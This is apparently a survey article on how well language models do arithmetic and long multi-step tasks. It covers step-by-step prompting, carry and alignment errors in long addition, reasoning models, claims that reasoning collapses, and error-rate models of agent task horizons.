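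|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Question and the added phrase | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight solved examples with written steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The exact wording made a large difference. Of sixteen phrases the researchers tried on MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" did best. Accuracy was 57.5 percent with "Let's think" and 15.5 percent with "Abrakadabra!", slightly lower than with no phrase. As with the solved examples, adding "Let's think step by step" did little for small models or single-step problems.

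The question-only prompt ended with words that made the model give a number immediately, so comparing against its scores somewhat exaggerates the phrase's effect. But adding eight solved examples that showed no working closed only a small part of the gap, so the low baseline was not the main reason for the gain.

The single-phrase experiment reveals more about what the model had already learned. Eight solved problems show the model how to set out a solution, so some of the skill might come from the examples. Five words that don't mention arithmetic can hardly teach a method, so the model must already have learned how to work through such problems, though the usual way of testing it had not shown this.

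### Jumps that come from the prompt

Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation, and better elicitation can look exactly like a more capable model. The best published scores rose steeply in 2022, but part of that rise came from a prompt that would have worked two years earlier. Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" also greatly improved the scores of the original GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

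When a gain in accuracy depends on a large model and a good prompt together, there is no unique way to divide it between them. PaLM's scores on GSM8K are an example. Accuracy rose by 52 points, from 4.9 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model answering directly to 56.9 percent for the 540-billion-parameter model with written steps. If one increases the size first, size accounts for 13 points and the prompt for 39. If one changes the prompt first, which is equally correct, the prompt accounts for a loss of about 1 point and size for a gain of 53.

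Written steps make a model's performance harder to forecast in two ways. Extrapolating from the 4.9 and 9.6 percent that the smaller PaLM models scored when answering directly would have given a forecast of about 19 percent for the largest model. That is close to the 17.9 percent it scored when answering directly, but far below the 56.9 percent it could reach with written steps. And someone who had tried written steps only on models below 10 billion parameters would have concluded that they hurt performance.

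Wei, Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The same is true of any single way of testing, including their own. When Kojima and colleagues had PaLM write several solutions after the added phrase and took the most common answer, its score on GSM8K rose from 43.0 to 70.1 percent, again with the same parameters. A low score on a test for a dangerous ability may likewise mean only that nobody has yet found a better prompt.

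### Models trained to reason

Developers no longer have to rely on users to find the right prompt. In 2021, Nye and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as a next step, with larger rewards for correct answers that used fewer tokens. Developers now train reasoning models in broadly this way. The model writes many solutions, a program or another model checks the results, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that succeeded more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example. This training changes the model's parameters, so it can improve the model's reasoning as well as bring out abilities it already had.

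Multiplication gave an early measure of the difference. In an interview with the University of Waterloo, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng described tests in which GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while o1 began to struggle only beyond nine digits. Deng thought this limit suggested that o1 had not learned the principle, since a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can also multiply ten-digit ones. That may be right, but a model that used the correct method and made occasional mistakes would also fail more often on longer numbers, because multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products and multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81.

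Kreitner and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind on newer models. They gave each model 500 multiplications of numbers with up to 15 significant digits, some of them decimals, and counted an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right. The table compares the same models with little or no reasoning and with the most reasoning the settings allowed.

| Model | Accuracy, little or no reasoning | Average tokens | Accuracy, maximum reasoning | Average tokens |
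|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 12 | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 101 | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 22 | 27.8% | 13,698 |

GPT-5 failed most of the multiplication problems when it answered directly but solved nearly all of them when it wrote out intermediate steps. The researchers also measured how many leading digits were right before the first error, and their figures imply that GPT-5's wrong direct answers had roughly the first three digits right on average. One short response was therefore enough for a good estimate of the product, but usually not for all its digits. Written steps made much less difference in addition, where GPT-5 scored 76.6 percent without them and 98.4 percent with them.

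Longer reasoning did not guarantee better results. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the most and scored the lowest, while OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B reached 87.2 percent with an average of only 1,820 tokens. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the companies' own systems used them anyway, so they treat those systems' scores as upper bounds. Hidden calculator use is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because DeepSeek v3.1, whose parameters are public, also tripled its score.

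Kreitner and colleagues consider long written calculations a poor workaround, because a model that uses thousands of tokens on one multiplication has less room for the rest of a problem. They represent each number as a single token to try to move the calculation back inside the network.

A June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 have since got all 35 of their multiplications right. In the first run, in May 2025, average success fell from 96 percent on the easiest problem to zero on the hardest, a nine-digit multiplication, according to *Are LLMs any good at mental math*. But the update also corrects the answer key for the hardest problem, because JavaScript had rounded the expected product. A model that gave the exact answer in 2025 would probably have been marked wrong, so some of the apparent improvement on that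 problem may come from the correction.

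## Where accuracy on long arithmetic runs out

Reasoning models can multiply longer numbers than GPT-3 could add, but accuracy still tends to fall as the numbers grow. The decline is easiest to study in addition, where the method is the same at every length. A person who can add two 10-digit numbers on paper can add two 100-digit numbers by repeating the same steps more times.

### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

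The most detailed test is *AI-rithmetic*, which researchers at Google published in February 2026. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers to add, or 10,000 problems in all. They gave every problem to six models: GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, and Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. They also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could write and run code. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer."

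The researchers scored replies leniently. They ignored commas, and if a reply contained several numbers, they counted it as correct when any of them was the right sum. The prompt kept intermediate steps out of the reply, but a reasoning model could still work through them privately first, so not all the scores measure what a model can do without those steps.

Most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, and all six without code execution fell well below 100 percent on longer numbers. GPT-5 made by far the fewest mistakes of the six and got roughly 70 percent or more right even on the longest numbers. Accuracy declined unevenly, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

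### Misaligned numbers and borderline carries

Many of the mistakes came from misaligning the two numbers. The correct sum of 40,718,263 and 25,130,594 is 65,848,857. If the second number slips one place to the right, the model in effect adds 407,182,630 and 25,130,594 and gets 432,313,224. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a misalignment if at least its first six digits matched the sum that a shift of up to ten places would give. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002 percent of the time.

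Many other errors came from columns whose sum was just large enough to carry or just too small. In 524 + 345, the units add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 869, but a model that carries anyway writes 879. In 524 + 346, the units add up to 10, so a 1 carries and the answer is 870, but a model that misses the carry writes 860. The researchers call these close carry errors and identified them by the first wrong digit from the left. A random digit there would fit the definition only about 2 percent of the time.

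The table shows how many of each model's mistakes were misalignments or close carry errors. The tokenization of Claude and Gemini is inferred, mainly from token counts given by their developers' software.

| Model | Share of mistakes explained | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
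| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers. Some models also gave answers at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum, occasionally thousands of digits long.

Exact match scores all of these answers as zero, though some are much closer to correct than others. A single wrong carry in an 80-digit sum can leave almost every other digit correct, whereas a misalignment makes most of the digits wrong. When the researchers counted the edits needed to correct each wrong answer, most models' mistakes fell into two clusters, one needing few edits and one needing many.

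### A rhythm of three digits

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits in each number was a multiple of three, and the difference was too large to be chance. The likely reason is the tokenizer, which groups digits in threes from the left, as those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. GPT-5 seems to make more mistakes when the last token has only one or two digits.

The researchers looked for the same three-digit cycle in the other models' misalignments. They found a strong one in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also group digits in threes, and none in the Gemini and Gemma models, which tokenize each digit separately. The size of the shifts also fits this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which is one full token in each case.

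Single-digit tokens are not necessarily better for long addition, since the models that used them tended to misalign numbers more often overall. Longer tokens may help because they leave fewer positions to match up, but they may lose part of that advantage when a number ends in a token of a different length.

The regular rise and fall in accuracy also affects how one should test a model. GPT-5 would score higher if tested only on numbers of 30, 60 and 90 digits than on numbers of 31, 61 and 91, and the added difficulty of one more digit would explain little of the difference.

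### Whether carry errors are independent

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum have a borderline carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and nine add up to 10. A carry from the column to the right changes which pairs are borderline but not how many.

The researchers proposed a simple model of close carry errors. It assumes that a language model handles every other column correctly and gets each borderline carry wrong with the same probability p, regardless of what happened earlier. The chance of a correct answer with n borderline carries is then

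(1 − p)^n.

Errors compound as in the per-digit formula, but only across the columns with borderline carries. If the chance of error in each of these columns, p, is 0.05, a sum with 15 of them comes out right 46 percent of the time.

To test whether errors are independent, the researchers selected problems with exactly 15 borderline carries, typically about 75 digits long. They counted how many of these carries each model got right, from left to right, before its first error on one. If errors are independent and each borderline carry has a chance p of error, the chance of exactly i correct carries followed by an error is p(1 − p)^i, so the first error is less likely at each later position. First errors would be more concentrated at the beginning if some problems confused a model from the start, and more of them would come late if a model became less reliable as it went along.

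The observed pattern was often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last borderline carry, which fits a general improvement on the lowest digits. The researchers chose p to match each model's overall error rate on these problems, so the test concerns only where the errors fell. GPT-5 made too few close carry errors to provide much evidence for or against the prediction.

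Research on a much smaller model suggests a possible mechanism. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers and examined the model's internal state as it wrote each digit. They calculated a "carry potential", which treats the column sums to the right as a decimal. If the next column adds up to 9 and the one after it to 6, the potential is 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96. The correct carry is the whole-number part, here 0.

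Because the network's internal states changed gradually as the potential rose, Wen and colleagues suggest that the network estimates the potential with some random error and then rounds down. Estimating 0.96 as 1.01 would produce a false carry, while a similar error near 0.5 would do no harm. Mistakes were indeed concentrated where the potential was close to a whole number. The correct information was often still in the network when it wrote the wrong digit, and the researchers could correct many mistakes by comparing two quantities read from its internal state.

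This would explain why errors are more likely when a column sums to 9 or 10. Separate random errors in each column would also make mistakes roughly independent. But it is only an inference that large commercial models work the same way.

The noisy-carry explanation works less well for multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products. For two-digit multiplication in Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy-carry model fitted the errors worse than a flat line. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent by chance. This parity effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma models of similar size. Because multiplication errors follow different patterns, one cannot predict the limits of multiplication by fitting the carry formula to addition.

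### Newer models

Ni's tests cover newer models than the Google study did. Their benchmark has 44 combinations of task and number format. These include comparing fractions and counting digits as well as arithmetic, so the scores are not directly comparable with accuracy on addition. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers.

| Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
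| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4 | 85.0 |

On the longer inputs, GPT-5.4 got 65.2 percent of the digits right, but a far smaller share of its answers were fully correct. With high thinking, Gemini 3 used 21 times as many tokens per request as with minimal thinking but did worse on the shorter inputs.

These models are no longer the strongest. In the informal multiplication test from June 2026, three newer models got every product right, which suggests that the limits have risen since. Long written reasoning seems to account for much of the increase, so it matters how much further the limits can rise with even longer reasoning.

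### More examples and longer reasoning

Adding more solved examples to the prompt soon stops helping. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained small networks from scratch on sums mixed with text from Shakespeare. Including one solved sum in the prompt greatly improved accuracy, but a second and third made no significant difference.

The content of the examples hardly mattered. In a network trained only on addition, examples with wrong answers helped almost as much as correct ones. Another network, trained on five kinds of problem, got 88.0 percent of additions right with no examples, 96.5 percent with examples of addition and 97.1 percent with examples of sines. The network evidently used the examples to determine what sort of text to continue, not to learn how to add. One example is usually enough for that, which may be why the 13-billion-parameter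 version of GPT-3 did better on three-digit sums with one example than with fifty.

Longer reasoning can eventually do harm. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat reasoning as a series of choices that narrows N possible answers down to one. They argue that the error in a single choice among m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d measures how many independent features of the input matter. If the model reaches the answer in n equal steps, each step has N^(1/n) options, and the total error is at most proportional to

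n × N^(2/(nd)).

Each added step makes the individual choices easier but gives the model another chance to go wrong. The total error is lowest at n = (2/d) × ln N steps, where N is the number of possible answers. Suppose N is a million and d is 4. In relative units, the error is 1,000 with one step, 30 with three, 19 with seven, 23 with fourteen and 36 with twenty-eight. Almost all the reduction comes from the first few steps, and the increase after seven steps is small by comparison.

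Nadgir and colleagues used different prompts to vary the length of reasoning. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of maths problems and DeepSeek-V3 on problems from a maths competition. Error was usually lowest at an intermediate length, though the hardest competition problems showed no clear best length. They say these experiments do not prove that a best length exists. Different prompts can change the quality of the reasoning as well as its length.

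*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as sorting a list or finding its average. OpenAI's o3 scored 97 percent at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and GPT-5 scored 97 percent at medium and high. Scores that high leave little room to improve, so this is weak evidence of a general ceiling. In Kreitner and colleagues' multiplication test, where GPT-5 started from a much lower score, more reasoning helped it a great deal.

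The ordinary version of Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9 percent with an average of 379 tokens, while the version trained to reason scored 72.2 percent with an average of 6,066. Srivastava and colleagues found that many long answers contained repeated checks of the same result or contradicted earlier correct steps.

### Claims that reasoning collapses

Some researchers make a stronger claim, that accuracy collapses rather than just declines once a problem passes a certain complexity. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an early example from Dziri and colleagues' 2023 work on multiplication, in which GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit products right but only 4 percent of four-digit products.

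The number of one-digit products grows from 9 to 16 between these two tasks. If those products were the only source of error and each was equally reliable, a score of 59 percent on the shorter problems would imply about 39 percent on the longer ones. Accuracy fell much further than that, so the additions, the carries or the method itself must also have become less reliable. The collapse at four digits was a limit of GPT-4 as tested and did not apply to later models. GPT-5 was nearly always right on much longer numbers when it could reason at length.

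Patil and colleagues tested seven models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, asking them to solve each problem step by step. One task was to add up a list of one-digit products, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4. All seven models solved every problem with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30. Because model size made no difference, the researchers attribute the collapse to a fixed limit on working memory in the transformer design.

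That conclusion is doubtful. A model that writes out its steps can record each of the 30 products and keep a running total, so it does not have to hold them all in memory. A cap on answer length, if one applied, would also stop large and small models at about the same point.

Another result suggests that something besides accumulating mistakes was involved. On chains of dependent steps, GPT-4o Mini solved all 50 problems with four steps and none of the 50 with five. The perfect score at four steps makes it very likely that the true success rate there was above 94 percent. If accumulating mistakes were the only cause, the rate at five steps would then be at least about 93 percent, far above the zero observed.

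Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made the best-known claim of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and near that point the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew.

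Critics replied that some of the failures came from the test. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, and a full list can be longer than the model is allowed to write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because the rules make it impossible to get six or more pairs across in a boat that holds three, but the test still counted these as failures. These objections don't apply to the smaller puzzles, such as ten disks, which need only 1,023 moves. But a model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would still complete a list of that length only 36 percent of the time, so a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the method.

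Experiments on arithmetic confirm that a limit on output can look like a collapse in ability. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) asked a small Qwen model to add step by step and allowed it 1,536 tokens. It got 15 percent of the 15-digit sums right and none of the 20-digit sums, but it ran out of tokens before answering 19 of the 20 longer problems. When Srivastava and colleagues limited the reasoning version of Phi-4 to 1,024 tokens, its score fell from 72.2 to 53.5 percent.

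A larger token budget does not always solve the problem. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On six-digit sums, the final version often kept writing without making progress, sometimes even with a very large budget. An answer cut off by the tester shows little about what the model could have done, but a failure to stop is a fault in the model. Tests should therefore report unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

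### What moves the limit

Changing how a network represents position can help it keep long numbers aligned. Ni describes Abacus Embeddings, which McLeish and colleagues introduced in 2024. These give each digit a signal showing its place within its number, so the network can match units with units and tens with tens. Combined with a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, they let small networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits add numbers of up to about 100 digits. However, developers generally have to include the change when they first train a model, so it offers little to someone using an existing one.

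Training on written procedures can help existing models. Lee and colleagues further trained three sizes of GPT-3 on 1,000 additions in different formats. The table shows the percentage of new sums that the largest model, Davinci, and the smallest, Ada, answered correctly.

| Training format | Davinci | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2 | 0.0 |
| Sum only | 34 | 0.3 |
| Sum with its digits reversed | 80.9 | 6.3 |
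| Brief working | 88.7 | 0.6 |
| Detailed working | 99.5 | 99.8 |

With detailed working, the smallest model did as well as the largest. But when Lee and colleagues trained networks from scratch, accuracy dropped sharply on lengths that weren't in the training data. A network did poorly even on a missing length that fell between lengths it had been trained on. Training on a procedure can make a model reliable over a range of lengths without giving it a method that works at any length.

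Rivadeneira Quintero tried to supply such a method directly by having an AI coding agent write new attention heads and neurons for addition into two small Qwen models, without training them on examples. All ten runs produced a model that made no mistakes on test sums of up to 30 digits, even though the agent could try it out only on numbers with 12 digits or fewer. When the larger Qwen model was instead lightly trained on 25,600 sums, its accuracy was 91.5 percent up to 12 digits, 13 percent from 13 to 20 digits, and zero beyond that. The added parts can still fail when five to eight columns in a row each add up to 9, which is rare in random numbers. A small transformer can therefore add 30-digit numbers without writing any steps, but ordinary training lacks a way to find the right parameters.

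For most practical purposes, it is simpler to let the model run code. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python program for each sum, and it was the only system in the Google study whose accuracy did not fall substantially with length. Python aligns the numbers and handles the carries, so borderline carries and uneven tokens limit accuracy only when the model works without code.

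Models with tools still make mistakes. Gemini's remaining mistakes occurred when it did not run any code or copied the result incorrectly. To add two 100-digit numbers with code, a model must copy 200 digits into the program and about 100 back into the answer. Srivastava and colleagues found that a calculator or a code tool raised accuracy on their basic tasks by 2 to 30 percentage points, but accuracy still collapsed as the problems grew.

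## Why small gains per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes

Under the scaling laws, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Yet the tasks that AI models can complete have grown longer quickly and fairly steadily. The two trends are compatible because a long task succeeds only if all or most of its steps do. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has little accuracy left to gain per step, but it can still cut its errors to a tenth.

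### From step accuracy to horizon length

Horizon length is the number of steps a model can complete without error at a given success rate, here 50 percent. It equals ln(0.5)/ln(p), the same formula as for digits, except that p is now the probability of getting a step right.

| Step accuracy | Errors per 10,000 steps | Horizon length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 100 | 69 steps |
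| 99.9% | 10 | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the horizon ten times as long, though a test of single steps might not detect a gain of less than one percentage point. An equal gain from 90 to 90.9 percent lengthens the horizon by less than one step.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out what step accuracy must do for the horizon to keep doubling. If the horizon starts at one step and doubles t times, the required accuracy is

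p = 2^(−1/2^t).

For horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, this gives per-step accuracies of 50, 71, 84, 92, 96, 98 and 99 percent. The gains shrink from 21 points to about one, so the accuracy curve flattens even while the horizon keeps doubling. Accuracy that levelled off at 99.5 percent would look much the same on a chart, but the horizon would stop growing at 138 steps. The error rate distinguishes the two cases, because it keeps roughly halving only if the horizon keeps doubling.

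### Carrying out a plan that is already given

Sinha and colleagues then measured how long a task real models can complete. They suspected that critics such as Shojaee and colleagues had mistaken failures to carry out a plan for failures of reasoning, so they designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge.

The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

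The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant step accuracy of about 95.5 percent would have a horizon of 15 turns.

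Larger models completed longer tasks, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size. The researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from one family. When they tested the parts of the task separately, the models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers, but their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total. Most of the difficulty came from keeping track of the total while also looking up numbers.

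### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so inherited mistakes do not explain the drop. The remaining explanations were that the model did worse because the text had become longer or because it had seen its own errors.

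Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the model's previous answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even after an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

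Larger models could complete longer tasks, but increasing size did not remove self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but still got worse when it did. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, earlier errors did not make them less accurate, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they may have worked out each turn afresh rather than noticed the errors.

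Self-conditioning cannot shorten the horizon as defined here, because the first mistake already ends the count. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.9 percent after a wrong step and 3.1 percent after a correct one, but the formula uses only the rate after an unbroken run of correct steps. The tendency of earlier errors to make later ones more likely matters when a task tolerates a few mistakes or allows time to repair them. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents (models that use tools over many steps). They judged that a similar pattern appeared in about 20 percent of failures on a test of general assistance, 33 percent in online shopping and 48 percent in simulated household tasks.

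### Many steps in one answer

In another experiment, the researchers gave each model a list of words all at once and found the longest list it could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled more than 100. The table shows the results for four other reasoning models, with the step accuracy the formula implies.

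| Model | Longest list | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5, the last model, was less than a fifth of a percentage point more accurate per step than the first, yet it handled a list 18 times as long. These lengths are for a threshold of 80 percent, and the formula would put the 50 percent horizons about three times higher.

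A list of numbers can be added in any order, so a model might not perform 2,176 steps one after another. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again helped greatly.

### When the error rate is not constant

The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to fail at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same assumption to agents, using data from METR, a research organisation that records how long its test tasks take people. Ord supposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. If it completes half of one-hour tasks, it completes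 a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

High reliability is then hard to reach. The tasks an agent completes 99 percent of the time are about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time, and requiring 99.9 percent cuts that length to about a tenth. At the seven-month doubling time METR had estimated, task length grows tenfold in about two years.

The half-life curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. But it puts the 80 percent horizon at about a third of the 50 percent horizon, while METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be four to six times shorter. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after seeing the data fitted with a more flexible curve, in which the success rate on tasks of length t is

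exp(−(t/s)^k), where s is a constant for each agent.

The half-life model is the case where k = 1. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The fitted value of k was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

Arithmetic departs from the formula in a different way. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small errors in attention build up over a long task and produce a wrong token only when they pass a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable parameters, a noise level r and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, accuracy on a task of length c is

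1 − e^(−1/(r × c²)).

Accuracy stays close to 100 percent on short tasks, then drops as tasks get longer. The researchers tested the formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models, using about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted well in most tests. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt made the model follow a fixed procedure. The researchers suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods for problems of different lengths.

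The next table compares success rates for three imaginary models with the same 50 percent horizon.

| Task length | Constant risk | Falling risk (k = 0.6) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 94% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 16% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 0.7% |

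A 50 percent horizon is therefore a poor guide to how a model does on much shorter tasks, where users may need near-certainty. When k is 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50 percent horizon, compared with a seventieth under constant risk. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the flexible one but gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long, and concludes that such horizons are very uncertain.

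### Hard tasks or late mistakes

The apparent fall in risk may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard, with a 50 percent chance of failure in each hour of work, and half are easy, with a 10 percent chance. An agent would complete 70 percent of one-hour tasks, 53 percent of two-hour tasks and 43 percent of three-hour tasks. When easy and hard tasks are combined, the hourly risk appears to fall from 30 to 24 to 19 percent, although it is constant within every task.

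Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that when a curve has k below 1, the risk of failure within each task can be falling, constant or rising. Repeated attempts at the same tasks provide more information, because an agent that fails mainly on hard tasks will tend to fail the same ones again. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that risk falls within a task, and some evidence that it rises for several of the strongest models.

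That analysis depends on the first hour of a long task being no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao checked a similar assumption with chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got the steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step task, it got them right in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop when Zhao doubled the task from 48 to 96 steps, and the longer lists explained about half of it.

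Steps can become harder as a task gets longer. When they do, raising the step accuracy measured on short tasks to a high power predicts too long a horizon. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) gives an example from older models. Qwen2.5-72B followed a chain of eight links, looking up one at a time, in 87 percent of attempts. At a constant error rate per link, it would have followed 16 links in 76 percent of attempts, but it succeeded in only 13 percent.

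Recent models still lose accuracy as steps are added. On one set of tasks in *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can build working 3D worlds in code, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short tasks. The drop was smaller when the model worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

### Repairing mistakes

The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If so, a model that gets 1 percent of tokens wrong would produce a correct 100-token answer only 37 percent of the time, and some critics have concluded that language models are bound to fail on long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the important errors are concentrated in a few key tokens and that models often correct themselves later in the text.

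Correcting errors can greatly lengthen a model's horizon. If a model errs on 1 percent of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors before they affect the result, its effective error rate falls to 0.1 percent, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693.

Models do not always repair even simple mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records with reasoning off, then raised one of its earlier counts by 10. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps every time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, also concludes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside feedback.

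Checks outside the model can also catch its errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move, they made separate calls to the model, giving it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, until one answer was three votes ahead. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted.

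If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

When p is 0.99, a lead of three cuts the error rate per step from one in a hundred to about one in a million, which would raise the horizon from 69 steps to roughly 670,000. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a million-step task needs about twice the lead of a thousand-step task.

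This works only if someone can divide the task into small steps in advance, the right answer is more likely than any wrong one, and different attempts don't share mistakes. Majority voting helped very little on the running sum that Sinha and colleagues tested. Their votes were all based on the same long history, which probably led to shared errors, whereas Meyerson and colleagues started each call afresh.

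### When returns do diminish

The horizon keeps doubling only while the error rate keeps halving. Suppose that 0.1 percent of steps fail for a reason that a better model cannot fix, such as an unreliable tool, and that the remaining error starts at 0.8 percent and halves with each new model. The horizon then grows from 77 steps to 138, 231, 346 and 462. Each gain is proportionally smaller than the last, and the horizon cannot exceed 693 steps.

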